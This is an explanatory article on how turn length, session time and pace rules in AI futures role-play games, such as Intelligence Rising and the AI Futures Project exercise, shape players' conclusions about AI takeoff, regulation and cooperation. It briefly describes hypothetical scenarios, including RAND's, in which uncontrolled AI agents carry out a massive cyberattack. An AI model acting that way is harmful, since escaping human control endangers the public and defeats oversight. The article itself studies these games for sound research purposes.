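# How turn length, session time and end conditions shape AI futures games

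## What AI futures games are and how they handle time

An AI futures game is a role-play exercise in which teams act out several months or years of future AI development. Most teams represent governments or AI companies, and in some games a player takes the part of an AI system. A facilitator runs the game, decides what the players' actions achieve and narrates the result. The format descends from wargames, which armed forces have long used to train officers and explore possible wars. Universities, think tanks, AI companies and insurers have hosted AI versions, and governments have begun to take part. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet members in a simulated AI crisis.

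AI futures games fit years of simulated AI progress into an afternoon, so they need rules about time. These rules set how much simulated time passes in a turn, how many minutes players get for it, how fast AI improves and when play stops. Any of them may shape the story. If players leave a session convinced that AI progress ends in a crisis, that conviction may come from the game's rules rather than from anything they learned about AI.

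### A turn of Intelligence Rising

The best-documented of these games is Intelligence Rising. Shahar Avin of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) conceived it after joining a three-person role-play about AI on a visit to Oxford in 2017. In the early, free-form version, players could attempt anything, and each turn covered two years. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a session typically continued until the emergence of radically transformative AI (RTAI), the most advanced AI in the game, with effects on the scale of the industrial or agricultural revolution. The designers built a structured version in 2019, and *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes its turn cycle.

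The four teams are the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies, for instance Alphabet and Tencent. At the start of a turn, the members of each team, usually two or three people, agree on a strategy. They can also visit other teams to bargain or make threats. Each team then commits to two policy actions, which can be anything the players can describe. The limit of two is meant to make attention scarce, so that a government busy with an election has less left over for AI. The players' slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, require at least one action to be public. The other can be kept secret between the team and the facilitator.

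Each team also assigns its AI researchers to projects on a technology tree, a preset chart of AI advances in which each one unlocks the next. Teams make these choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves all the choices together.

A preprint of the same study, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), gives examples of actions from which one can assemble a plausible turn. The Chinese government orders a secret cyber operation to break into Alphabet and copy its research. Alphabet opens research hubs in Europe and Africa. Tencent pays for university scholarships to attract talent, and the US government grants more visas to AI researchers. (Each team would have one more action to spend.)

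The facilitator now rolls several six-sided dice, and each five or six counts as a success, so a single die succeeds one time in three. If one success is enough, three dice succeed about 70 percent of the time. The facilitator also considers each team's scores for hard power, soft power, cyber power and budget, so the outcome of the Chinese operation depends partly on China's cyber power. The facilitator still uses a good deal of judgement. When a US team tries to nationalise a company, for example, the facilitator may demand extra rolls to represent opposition in Congress or a lawsuit by the company.

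Teams also receive the benefits of completed research in the same step. A team that completes the first general language model gains a point of talent and can then develop a product that adds to its budget or an automated propaganda tool that adds to its soft power. Finally, the facilitator describes what happened in the two years that have just passed, leaving out anything still secret, and the next turn begins from the new state of the world.

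Other exercises about future AI work differently. In a seminar wargame, participants talk through a scenario with a facilitator guiding them, and the organisers mainly want the discussion itself. In a matrix game, players propose actions and give reasons for and against their success. An adjudicator weighs the reasons, typically before a die roll decides the outcome. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) describes a version in which the adjudicator sets a difficulty that a twenty-sided die has to reach.

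### Terms for time and for AI progress

Turn length is the simulated time that one turn covers. Session time is the real time available for play. The compression ratio is simulated time divided by the session time used to play it.

A turn of Intelligence Rising covers two years in about 30 minutes, a compression ratio of about 35,000 to 1. Each minute that a team spends arguing corresponds to about 24 simulated days. A game that covers three months in the same half hour has a ratio of about 4,400 to 1, or three simulated days a minute.

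The pace rule sets how fast AI capability advances. It can be a technology tree or a fixed forecast that the facilitator follows. An end condition is any rule or limit that stops the game: a victory, a collective loss, a last turn, or the end of the group's booked time.

The remaining two terms describe AI progress, whether in a game or in the world. A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to far beyond it within months or less. A discontinuity is a jump in capability or events much larger than the preceding trend would suggest. People often confuse the two, but either can occur without the other. If AI capability has doubled every month for a year and keeps doubling at that rate as it passes the human level, the takeoff is fast but predictable from the trend. If spies copy a rival's best model overnight, their own country's capability jumps far above its trend, but the most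 advanced AI in the world is no more capable than it was the day before.

### Time settings of the main games

Turn lengths in published games range from a week to three years. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* forecast, runs an exercise in which AI advances at the forecast's pace. Steven Adler, who played the AI system in one session, reports that each 30-minute round covered a few months. On the EA Forum, a player of Intelligence Rising described a version with three-year turns.

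A game from RAND, a US research organisation, covers a much shorter period. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario called Robot Insurgency, set 12 to 18 months ahead, in which participants play senior US security officials. They first meet to discuss a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. They meet again one week later in game time and learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. The format is close to a seminar wargame, since participants debate and make recommendations without using scores or pieces.

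Two smaller games adapt the *AI 2027* material. Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, reworked the AI Futures Project's exercise for 19 leaders of the animal movement, who played it in Warsaw in September 2025. Contrary Research published the rules of a five-team game in which an AI model replaces the human facilitator.

| Game | Turn length | Real time per turn | Turns | Session time | Simulated span |
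|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising (Cambridge page) | 2 years | | | about 4 hours | 10–14 years |
| Intelligence Rising (player slides) | | about 30 minutes | 4–6 | | |
| AI Futures Project exercise | a few months | 30 minutes | | 6 hours or more (one participant's figure) | |
| Role-play posted on the EA Forum | 3 years | 30–40 minutes | 5 | | 15 years |
| RAND, Robot Insurgency | 1 week between turns | | 2 | 2 hours | about 1 week |
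| Sentient Futures, AGI x Animals | | | 4 | 3 hours | |
| Contrary Research | about 6 months | 6.5 minutes plus resolution | 6 | | mid-2026 to mid-2028 |

A blank cell marks a setting for which the published account of the game gives no figure.

The two rows for Intelligence Rising differ slightly, most likely because the number of turns varies by group and session. At two years a turn, 10 to 14 simulated years would take five to seven turns, while four to six turns would cover only 8 to 12 years. Seven half-hour turns would leave only half an hour of a four-hour session for introductions and a closing discussion. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* reports a session of four to five hours, or about three for an abbreviated version.

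Contrary Research's figures are also inconsistent, since six rounds of six months make three years but the stated span is two. The game still shows that shorter turns do not always mean less time compression. Each round has a 30-second briefing and three two-minute phases (open debate, private talks and submission of actions), for a total of six and a half minutes. Covering six months in that time gives a ratio of about 40,000 to 1, higher than in Intelligence Rising, even though the turn is only a quarter as long. If the two-year span is correct, a round covers four months and the ratio falls to about 27,000 to 1, which is still about six times that of a game with three-month turns played in half an hour each. Short turns give players more chances to act per simulated year, but not necessarily more time to think.

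A compression ratio is also an average, so it can hide how unevenly time passes in a game. The RAND exercise covers one week in two hours, a ratio of 84 to 1. But the participants are acting out a meeting, which takes about as long as a real one, so nearly all of the week passes between turns. Time in Intelligence Rising is similarly uneven, on a larger scale. Two ministers negotiate a treaty at the speed of ordinary conversation, and then a few minutes of narration cover two years of consequences.

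### The evidence from 43 games

Most of what is known about how such games unfold over many simulated years comes from the facilitators of Intelligence Rising. The study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total, or about four and a half hours each.

Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of his team's two-hour exercises across nine crisis scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. That is more sessions than the Intelligence Rising team ran, but about half the total session time. At least one of the scenarios, Robot Insurgency, stops after a week of game time, so it is of little use for studying how a decade of AI progress plays out.

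Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher facilitated the 43 games. All three had helped design the game, and they co-wrote the study. After each game they were supposed to fill in a report form, with space for any changes to the format and for the main events of the early, middle, late and final stages. They did so for 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator had also written a report for the client.

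The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any of the games, organised the recall. He gave each facilitator a refresher document containing their own forms. The facilitators then separately listed their answers to three agreed questions, one of which was about recurring storylines, strategies and player behaviours. In a joint session, they grouped the answers into clusters and discussed them. This procedure is more careful than just asking three people what they remember, but much of the data still comes from memory, and some of the games had taken place nearly four years earlier. The facilitators had also shared lessons throughout the period, so similar answers from all three are not independent observations.

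Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that the facilitators push the narrative in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly, and that the pool of players was narrow. At least 39 of the 43 games included people working in, or training for work in, AI development or governance. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, where concern about AI risk is high. The paper mostly reports its findings as "often", "usually" or "in quite a few games", and gives few counts.

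The study is still useful. If three facilitators remember the same thing happening repeatedly, the game probably does tend to produce it under these rules and with players like these. It is harder to tell which rule is responsible, because the core rules did not change significantly over the whole period. There are no games with six-month turns to compare with the games with two-year turns.

More than one team often reaches RTAI on the final turn. Real AI races might be that close, or the teams might have been a year apart and looked simultaneous only because each turn covers two years. Players who expected the game to end may also have saved their push for the last opportunity, and the facilitator sometimes introduces a research breakthrough that every team can use. All 43 games used the same rules, so their results aren't enough to distinguish between these possible explanations.

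Only the setting varied a great deal. Some groups played online and others in person, and the facilitators found players in the same room more engaged and more inventive, though they saw no direct effect on the stories. Session time may also have varied, since there was an abbreviated version. Gruetzemacher told Axios that his team had spent a lot of time on a shorter game and that "it just doesn't work". His judgment as a designer is some evidence, but he didn't compare outcomes. Readers can't make that comparison themselves, because the study's list of games includes the date, facilitator, type of client, location and whether the client paid, but not the number of turns or the hours played.

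Comparing Intelligence Rising with other games gives limited evidence about the effect of turn length. The AI Futures Project's exercise has much shorter turns, but its pace rule and roles also differ, so any of these could explain a difference in outcomes. A cleaner test would be to run the same game with similar groups and change only the turn length.

Some effects of the time rules follow directly from the rules and need no such test. In Intelligence Rising, a government team commits both of its policy actions for a two-year turn before it learns what its rivals have done in that turn. If something alarming happens in the third simulated month, the team cannot respond until the next turn.

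## Turn length and what can happen within one turn

The same delay applies to every team and every kind of event. Suppose a turn runs from January 2030 to December 2031. Alphabet assigns its researchers to build a system that finds software vulnerabilities automatically, and the Chinese government orders a secret operation to copy Alphabet's research. The US government knows about neither plan and spends its two actions on visas and chip factories. The facilitator then resolves all the orders and narrates the result. Alphabet's system works by the end of April 2030, Chinese spies have a copy by July, and in spring 2031 hackers use it to close several American ports.

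A real US government would have 20 months between the first of these events and the end of 2031. It could tighten security at Alphabet in May, before the theft, or retaliate in August. The players can do neither, because they hear about the breakthrough, the theft and the attack within the same few minutes and can first respond in their orders for January 2032. One turn is therefore the shortest interval in which a team can act, see what the others did and act again. If a chain of events takes less time than that, the facilitator narrates it and the players can't intervene.

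Players have some ways around this. Teams meet before they commit to their actions, so they can react to each other's intentions. A team could also submit a conditional order, such as sanctions on any country that steals a model, because a policy action can be anything the players can describe. But a conditional order only helps with events the team foresaw, and the facilitator still has to judge how soon the government discovers the theft and how quickly the sanctions have an effect.

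Resolving everything together also obscures the order of events. Suppose the US team had ordered better protection for Alphabet in the same turn as the Chinese operation. The outcome depends heavily on whether the protection was in place before the operation began, but both orders cover 2030 and 2031, so the facilitator has to decide with dice or judgement. The longer the turn, the more of these sequences the facilitator has to make up.

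### A nine-month takeoff in a two-year turn

Teams write new orders at turn boundaries. If AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in nine months, players can act during that time only if a turn boundary falls within it.

Suppose a takeoff lasts D months, a turn lasts T months, and the takeoff is equally likely to start at any point in a turn. When D is less than T, the takeoff continues into the next turn only if it starts in the last D months of a turn, which has probability D/T. For a nine-month takeoff and two-year turns, this is 9/24, or 37.5%. The other 62.5% of the time, the takeoff starts and finishes within a single turn, so AI is already far beyond human level when the players next write orders.

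With three-month turns, the same nine months contain three decision points, so players can correct an earlier decision. For example, a government that orders a pause can find out three months later that a company has ignored it, and send inspectors. With two-year turns, the nine months contain a decision point in only 37.5% of cases. Even then, players give just one set of orders, and they learn whether those orders worked only after the takeoff is over.

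Assuming a random start is a simplification. In Intelligence Rising, teams receive the benefits of their research when the facilitator resolves the turn, so the facilitator has some control over when in the two-year turn a breakthrough happened. A facilitator who wanted players to experience the takeoff could start it just before a turn ends. The pace rule could also prevent such a fast takeoff. For instance, a technology tree that allowed only one advance per turn would stretch the takeoff over several turns.

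### Steady growth that looks like a jump

Long turns also change how ordinary growth looks. If some measure of AI capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) in a turn of T months. With an illustrative doubling time of four months, it grows by a factor of 64 in a two-year turn and about 1.7 in a three-month turn.

AI capability can be measured, for example, by the length of task a system can complete, in hours of human work. If players start with a system that can complete one-hour tasks, they will have one that can complete tasks of about 1 hour 40 minutes after a three-month turn, or 64-hour tasks (eight working days) after a two-year turn.

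| Turn length | Chance that a nine-month takeoff contains no decision point | Average number of decision points in the takeoff | Growth per turn with a four-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 75% | 0.25 | 512 times |
| 2 years | 62.5% | 0.375 | 64 times |
| 1 year | 25% | 0.75 | 8 times |
| 6 months | 0% | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| 3 months | 0% | 3 | 1.7 times |

Slower growth weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. If capability doubles once a year, it multiplies by four in a two-year turn and by about 1.2 in a three-month turn.

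Players see capability only at turn boundaries, so they can mistake steady growth for a discontinuity. If capability was already doubling every four months, a 64-fold increase over a two-year turn continues the trend. But players would see the same level at the end of the turn if capability stood still for 23 months and then rose 64-fold in the last month. A player who has seen only two or three of these readings can't tell the two histories apart, and the second is the more natural guess for someone who has just heard that everything changed since the last round.

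Long turns therefore hide the course of a fast takeoff and make steady growth look like a jump. Players could come away thinking that AI advances in leaps and that nobody has time to intervene, even if the designers believed neither. A facilitator can correct the first impression by describing progress month by month. The second is harder to correct because the players had no time to intervene in the game.

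Shorter turns let players see the intermediate steps. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, the AI system that Adler played became more capable with each round, which covered a few months, so the other players had several chances to respond as it gradually improved.

### Slow governments

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe government policy in Intelligence Rising as "reactive and slow". Government teams mostly dealt with harms that new AI products had already caused. Even when companies were pursuing RTAI or automating jobs on a large scale, some government players were still working on misinformation, data governance and autonomous weapons. The game tracks global stability on a ten-point scale. In the facilitators' example, stability starts at 7 and drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because of hostile acts between the US and China and unaddressed harms from AI.

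Some of this slowness comes from giving each government two policy actions per two-year turn. Over the 10 to 14 years that CSER gives as the usual span, a government takes 10 to 14 policy actions in total. US elections happen every two turns, so a president has four actions per term. According to the facilitators, US teams sometimes use their actions in the turn before an election solely to improve their party's chances, which leaves the president two actions for everything else in that term.

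The limit affects companies less, because their AI research doesn't use up policy actions. A company can advance the frontier every turn and still take all its policy actions, while a government has to use half its turn to regulate the result.

The one-turn delay adds to the problem. In Intelligence Rising, AI applications can have harmful consequences, called "concerns", that players can try to reduce. If a company completes a system in turn one and it raises a concern, the government can address it in its orders for turn two, but the facilitator resolves those orders together with the companies' research for that turn. By the time the regulation takes effect, the next generation of AI may have arrived with its own concerns. A government that waits for evidence of harm therefore tends to regulate a generation late, whoever plays it.

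If harms appear at random moments, the average wait until the next set of orders is half a turn. That is 12 months in a game with two-year turns and about six weeks in a game with three-month turns. At the four-month doubling time used earlier, AI becomes eight times as capable in 12 months but only 1.3 times as capable in six weeks.

A wait of one year may be realistic for regulation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that regulators have usually had to catch up with new technology, citing cars, where death rates began to bottom out only after roughly a hundred years of regulation, and social media, which went unregulated for over a decade. By this standard, a government that responds within two years is quick, though it looks slow in the game because AI changes so much in that time. But real governments can meet within days in an emergency, as the officials do in RAND's exercise, and players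 of Intelligence Rising cannot do this between turns.

The facilitators say they drew on the history of regulation and designed the game so that companies race ahead and create concerns unless governments regulate early or invest in foresight. It's therefore unsurprising that companies race ahead in most games. The more informative result from the 43 games is that players rarely escape this default, although the rules allow them to.

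Several of the facilitators' observations concern choices that the rules leave open. Government players struggled to invent effective regulations and seldom seemed aware that early choices would limit what they could do later. In some games they took strong action on AI safety early on, then moved on to other goals. Two-year turns don't force any of this. A team with only two actions can still use both on a problem it expects in the next turn, and arguably has more reason to, since it knows a late response will be very late.

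So the rules account for much of the governments' slowness, but less of their reactiveness. A version with three-month turns would help separate the two, because governments would have eight times as many opportunities to act. If they still waited for harm to occur, the rules would be a poor explanation for their reactiveness.

### Reaction time and cooperation

Slow reactions may also make it harder for teams to cooperate. Suppose the US and China agree to slow down AI development, and one of them secretly breaks the agreement at the start of a two-year turn. It then has up to two years of undisturbed progress before the other can respond. With three-month turns, the cheater would have at most three months, and cheating would be less attractive.

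Economists have tested this idea in the laboratory. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) had pairs of students play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each earned 10 points. If both defected, each earned 4 or 8, depending on the version. If just one defected, the defector earned 14 or 18 and the other player got nothing. Each player therefore earned more by defecting, whatever the other did, but both earned less if they both defected than if they both cooperated.

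Each pair played for 60 seconds, and then the experimenters matched everyone with new partners, for 32 periods in total. There were three treatments:

- In continuous time, players could switch between cooperating and defecting whenever they liked. They saw their partner's current choice on the screen and earned points at a rate that depended on both choices.
- In the second treatment, the experimenters divided the minute into eight subperiods of 7.5 seconds. Players learned what their partner had chosen only at the end of each subperiod.
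- In one-shot play, they learned it only at the end of the minute.

The three treatments had the same game length and possible earnings, and differed only in how often players could respond to each other. After the first 12 periods, when behaviour had settled, the median rate of mutual cooperation was 89% in continuous time, 25% with eight subperiods and 0% in one-shot play.

The payoffs mattered too, especially with eight subperiods. When defection was least tempting, the median pair cooperated 75% of the time with eight subperiods and 93% in continuous time. When defection was most tempting, the figures were 0% and 81%. Fast reactions allowed cooperation even with payoffs that ruled it out at a slower pace.

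In a second set of sessions, Friedman and Oprea fixed the payoffs at 18 for a lone defector and 4 for mutual defection, and varied the number of subperiods from 2 to 60. Cooperation never became established with two or four subperiods. It rose as the subperiods got shorter, and with 60 one-second subperiods it came close to the level in continuous time.

Their explanation is that a defector profits only until the other player reacts. With these payoffs, defecting against a cooperator earns 8 extra points per minute. If the game has two subperiods, the defector keeps this advantage for half a minute and gains 4 points, a large gain when full cooperation earns 10. With 60 subperiods, the gain is about 0.13 points. The other player then usually defects too, and both are worse off while this lasts. Fast reactions also keep the loss from a failed offer of cooperation small, because the player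 who made it can withdraw it almost immediately.

Friedman and Oprea turned this into a formula. Let x be the payoff of a lone defector, y the payoff when both defect, and τ the time it takes to react, as a share of the whole game. Under their assumptions, the predicted median share of time spent cooperating is

1 − √2 · x · τ / (10 − y),

or zero where this is negative. For x = 18 and y = 4, it comes to about 1 − 4.24τ. The prediction is no cooperation with four subperiods, 47% with eight and 93% with 60, and the experimental results were close to this line.

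The formula depends on the delay as a share of the whole game, which is set by the number of turns rather than their length in months. In a game with five turns, the delay is one fifth whether each turn covers two years or three months. For these payoffs, the formula gives about 15% cooperation in either case, compared with 89% for a game with 40 turns. These figures can't serve as forecasts for an AI futures game, because nobody knows its payoffs. But most published games have four to six turns, a range in which cooperation in the laboratory was rare or absent. This suggests that shortening the turns but keeping only five of them will do little to help players cooperate.

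There are several reasons to doubt that the result transfers neatly:

- The students were anonymous and had no way to negotiate. Teams in an AI futures game talk before every turn, and this may sustain cooperation that would otherwise fail.
- The students always found out what their partner had done. Teams in Intelligence Rising can keep one action secret, so shorter turns only help if they also detect cheating sooner.
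- Students who defected early in the minute usually returned to cooperation, and pairs eventually resumed mutual cooperation in 85% of these cases. If a team uses one turn of cheating to reach RTAI first, the others may never get the chance to retaliate.
- The students had a dozen periods of practice before the ones that count in the main results. Most groups play an AI futures game once.

The most serious of these is the chance that one turn of cheating decides the game, because the mechanism depends on a reaction that hurts the defector.

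Theoretical results are also mixed. Friedman and Oprea cite a 1993 model by Huberman and Glance in which cooperation disappears when players move at different times, which suggests that simultaneous turns can boost cooperation artificially. But the laboratory result fits a real case with few players and high stakes. In the early 1990s, US airlines began to use a computer system that let them monitor rivals' prices and adjust their own quickly. According to the US Department of Justice, this made it easier for them to keep prices high together, which cost consumers up to $2 billion.

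### Choosing a turn length

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) lists turn length among the features that distinguish one wargame from another, with turns ranging from real time to cycles of months or even years. It adds that "real-time" computer simulations also advance in cycles, each lasting a few seconds to a few minutes.

A chapter of an online book on game design, *Time, Space, and the Hex*, ties turn length to the scale of the conflict. Tactical games use minutes to hours, operational games days or weeks, and strategic games months or seasons. The chapter also suggests checking that no unit can move further in a turn than it could in reality. For example, a division should not be able to cross France in a one-week turn.

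By this guide, two-year turns are long even for a strategic game, but they can still pass the sanity check. If AI can go from human level to far beyond it in nine months, a game that allows this within a two-year turn is realistic about speed. AI futures games therefore need a second check, that nothing players are supposed to influence can start and finish between two decisions. A turn no longer than the takeoff guarantees one decision point during it, and a turn of half that length guarantees two, so players can act and then correct themselves. For a nine-month takeoff, guaranteeing two decision points requires turns of at most four and a half months.

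Two historical cases in the handbook show why the right turn length depends on the question. In 1905, Major General Grierson ran a five-month British Army wargame about a war between Germany and France, with detailed planning in real time. The Admiralty had expected to ship the army across the Channel in seven days. In the game it took 34, and the Germans won before Britain and Belgium could organise a sufficient response. If Grierson had used two-month turns, a crossing of either length would have fitted into the first turn, and the players could easily have missed the delay.

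The other case is *Gulf Strike*, a commercial board game that its designer adapted for the US Joint Staff on the day Iraq attacked Kuwait in August 1990. When planners played it, the war took two turns and ended with almost no American losses. This was useful because the planners wanted to know how the war would go. A two-turn game would have been much less useful for practising decisions during the war, which is closer to what most AI futures games are for.

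A game that uses short turns throughout takes a long time to play. At half an hour per turn, ten years of three-month turns would take 20 hours. One compromise is to start with long turns and shorten them as events speed up. Two two-year turns, one one-year turn and four three-month turns cover six years in seven turns, or three and a half hours. The idea has precedents in wargaming. The 2019 handbook of Wargame Developments, a wargaming group, has an entry for "variable-length bounds" ("bound" is another word for a turn).

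Designers could also base turn length on how fast AI capability grows. For capability to grow fourfold each turn, a turn must last two doubling times. That gives two-year turns while capability doubles every year, eight-month turns when it doubles every four months, and three-month turns when it doubles every six weeks.

The other rules then have to change. If teams keep two actions per turn, a government goes from one action a year to eight. Governments may act that quickly in a crisis, but the change could also make them look more capable just when AI becomes dangerous. Elections would have to follow the calendar instead of coming every second turn. When the facilitator announces the first short turn, every player learns that something important is about to happen.

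An event-driven clock goes further and removes fixed turns. The facilitator moves time forward until something happens that a team would want to respond to, and then stops. Players might pass through three quiet years in a minute, then make four decisions about a single week. The drawback is that the facilitator chooses which events deserve a response, and players may take every stop as a hint.

Designers can keep fixed turns and add interrupts instead. For example, each team could hold back one action and use it at any point in the facilitator's narration. In the stolen AI scenario, the US team could interrupt at the theft in July 2030 and act before the attack on the ports.

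Intelligence Rising already gives teams an extra decision point in two situations. When teams have signed a treaty on AI, the facilitator may ask each of them in secret whether it will comply or try to cheat. And in almost all games, the facilitator offers a team that is about to deploy RTAI the choice to delay because of safety concerns. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team has taken this option, so an extra decision point doesn't guarantee a different decision.

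Matrix games reduce the delay in another way, because the debate about an action leads directly to an outcome, according to the UK Ministry of Defence. If a game resolves each action before the next player proposes one, later players can respond within the same turn. But the last player then has the most information, so the order of play should change each turn.

Designers could test these options with AI players, which can play far more games than human groups. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes software that uses language models to play open-ended wargames and can run fully automated games many times. In the paper's own trial, six people worked on a geopolitical scenario with AI assistants, and the paper reports no comparison of turn lengths.

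Such a test would need at least three versions of a game. If designers only replace two-year turns with three-month turns, teams can react sooner but also take eight times as many actions. A third version, with three-month turns but only one action every eight turns, would keep the number of actions per year the same and change only the delay. Designers should also repeat the test with several language models, because some models might cooperate at any turn length. Brennan and colleagues found that one small model often leaned towards diplomacy even when its assigned character called for something else.

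## Who sets the speed of AI progress, and where the game begins

Whether a turn is too long depends on how fast AI advances, which players can control only to a limited extent. Designers may fix the speed with a technology tree or a forecast, or leave it to the facilitator. In each case, the speed of takeoff is mostly an input to the game, not a result of it. A group that plays through a nine-month takeoff can learn how hard it is to govern AI at that speed, but not whether a real takeoff would take nine months.

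### The facilitator's judgement

The early free-form games set the pace of AI progress in the simplest way, by leaving it to the facilitator's judgment. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes games of four to eight turns, each covering one or two years, with starting dates from 2020 to 2028. Players could launch research projects, lure researchers to another country or break up companies. The facilitator decided what effect these actions had, sometimes using a random number generator.

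In one game in Cambridge, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035, unemployment had reached 17.1%, a basic income kept most people content, and there were credible reports of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The facilitator decided how the technology progressed. Given the same player actions, another facilitator could have had AGI arrive in 2031, or not at all.

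Avin and colleagues acknowledge that results depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", which they tried to improve by keeping up with AI research. After each game, they also asked players to record where they disagreed with how the facilitator had resolved actions. This is a good way to catch an odd ruling on a single action, but it's probably worse at catching a pace that is too fast overall, because players have no other version of the future to compare it with.

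Under this rule, players can speed up or slow down AI by as much as the facilitator finds plausible. The facilitator also judges how much AI accelerates AI research, so one who expects this feedback to be strong will narrate a faster takeoff than one who doubts it.

### Climbing a technology tree

A technology tree reduces the facilitator's control over the speed of AI progress. In the structured 2019 game, each team had AI researchers, called "talent", and rolled one die for each unit of talent it assigned to a project. Intelligence Rising's designers later simplified the tree to two lanes with four levels.

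Suppose the leading team climbs one level per turn. It reaches the top in turn four, but the date depends on the turn length:

| Turn length | Team reaches level four | Time from level three to level four |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | year 8 | 2 years |
| 1 year | year 4 | 1 year |
| 6 months | year 2 | 6 months |
| 3 months | month 12 | 3 months |

If level three is roughly human-level AI and level four is far beyond it, the game with two-year turns has a slow takeoff and the game with three-month turns has a fast one, even though both use the same tree, teams and dice.

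Designers who shorten turns to give players more time to react also have to add levels to the tree or make each level harder to complete. Otherwise, AI advances eight times as fast per simulated year, and players still write only four sets of orders before a team reaches the top.

Dice rolls can slow a team's progress through the levels, but adding researchers speeds it up surprisingly little. Suppose a level requires one successful die. A team with three researchers then completes a level 70% of the time, so four levels take 5.7 turns on average, or 11.4 years with two-year turns. This is within the 10 to 14 years that CSER gives for a typical game. With six researchers, the chance per turn rises to 91% and the average time falls to 8.8 years. Even a hundred researchers would need eight years, because a team sees its results only when the turn ends and can't start on the next level before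 then. Extra researchers would matter more if higher levels required several successes.

The tree includes some feedback from AI to AI research, because the first general language model comes with an extra unit of talent. For a team with three researchers, this raises the chance of completing a level from 70% to 80%, a useful gain but far from an explosive one.

In a fast takeoff, each advance could make the next one come much sooner. If the first of four levels takes 24 months and each later level takes half as long as the one before, the last two take six and three months. A tree that allows one level per two-year turn stretches those nine months to four years. Extra talent can't fix this, because the turn sets the limit. Such a tree therefore rules out some fast takeoffs, even if it makes AI progress as a whole look quick.

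Players can still affect who gets to the top and when. A team can hire researchers, steal a rival's work or attack its laboratories. In one online game, China attacked Alphabet after the company openly began the final steps towards AGI. The attack left Alphabet with one unit of talent, so it could roll only one die for AGI, with a one-in-three chance of success, and the roll failed.

Stopping AI progress altogether is harder. The rules in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* require teams to assign all their talent every turn, so they can move researchers to safety work or products but can't leave them idle. The facilitator can also announce an "independent discovery", an advance by a company that nobody plays, so four teams can't freeze world technology just by agreeing to. This is realistic if many capable companies aren't represented in the game.

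It can also undermine cooperation. Earlier in the same online game, the teams had agreed to restrict research that would make AI more capable. They expected this to halt progress, but the facilitator explained that companies no one was playing, such as Sony and OpenAI, would continue. Alphabet and Tencent tried to use their influence to stop them but failed. Alphabet's player worried that one of these companies would reach transformative AI first, and reasoned that Alphabet should get there before them because it had done the most safety research.

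Other pressures came from China, which was building a large lead in cyber power, and from the US, which wanted Alphabet to break the agreement by doing some military research. But the outside companies gave Alphabet a reason to race that no treaty among the players could remove. The facilitator decided how fast those companies advanced.

### Following a forecast

The AI Futures Project bases the speed of AI progress in its game on its own forecast, *AI 2027*. As Adler explains, superhuman AI arrives in the forecast by the end of 2027, mainly because AI systems become more useful than the best human researchers for building their successors. Accelerating research is therefore central to the game, but it comes from the forecast and happens by default.

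Players can change the pace with drastic measures. In one session, missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power. In another, governments agreed to pause AI development. The facilitator then has to judge how long the strike or treaty delays AI progress, which restores some of the discretion facilitators have in free-form games.

Contrary Research's game also starts from a trajectory based on *AI 2027*, but a language model decides how the players' actions change it. In the preset trajectory, an intelligence explosion begins in late 2027, with AI systems making a year's progress every week. If that pace continued for a full six-month round, 26 years of progress would occur between two sets of orders. A team that wanted to prevent this would have to act in an earlier round.

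A forecast can represent a takeoff that a tree with two-year turns can't, but it also makes the outcome less informative. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page reports that most of its more than 30 runs ended with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The forecast sets the speed of AI and leads to superintelligence within months of the starting date, so this result mainly shows that players rarely stopped AI progress. The players' actions along the way are more informative. For example, governments sometimes failed to act and left power to the leading company.

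The *AI 2027* forecast drew on experience from more than a dozen tabletop exercises, and it now sets the pace of the game. A session that unfolds much as the forecast predicts is therefore not independent evidence for it.

This matters more if the game reaches a wide audience, because most players would presumably experience only one speed. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* is a call for a developer to build an online version, with the eventual goal of having millions of people play through a takeoff.

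### Letting the players' choices set the speed

A designer could let the speed of AI progress depend more on what players do. Suppose each of the four levels requires 24 research points, and the leading company earns one point a month at first. Each completed level doubles its research speed, so the levels take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, as in the earlier example. If the company moves half its researchers to safety work after level two, the last two levels take 18 months instead of nine. The players' own decision has gained them nine months, and the facilitator didn't have to guess its effect. Turns would need to be short, or the whole delay could fall within one turn.

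Even when each AI level doubles research speed, the designer decides whether a fast takeoff is possible. If each level also requires twice as many points as the one before, the two effects cancel out and every level takes 24 months. If the requirement triples each time, progress slows, and the levels take 24, 36, 54 and 81 months. Whether AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder is one of the main disputes about takeoff, and the designer has to assume an answer before play begins.

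Such a rule would at least make the assumption visible. Groups could play the same game with costs that stay constant, double or triple, and compare the results. With a single forecast or an unstated judgement, they can't easily separate the effects of their decisions from those of the pace.

### How realistic the chosen speeds are

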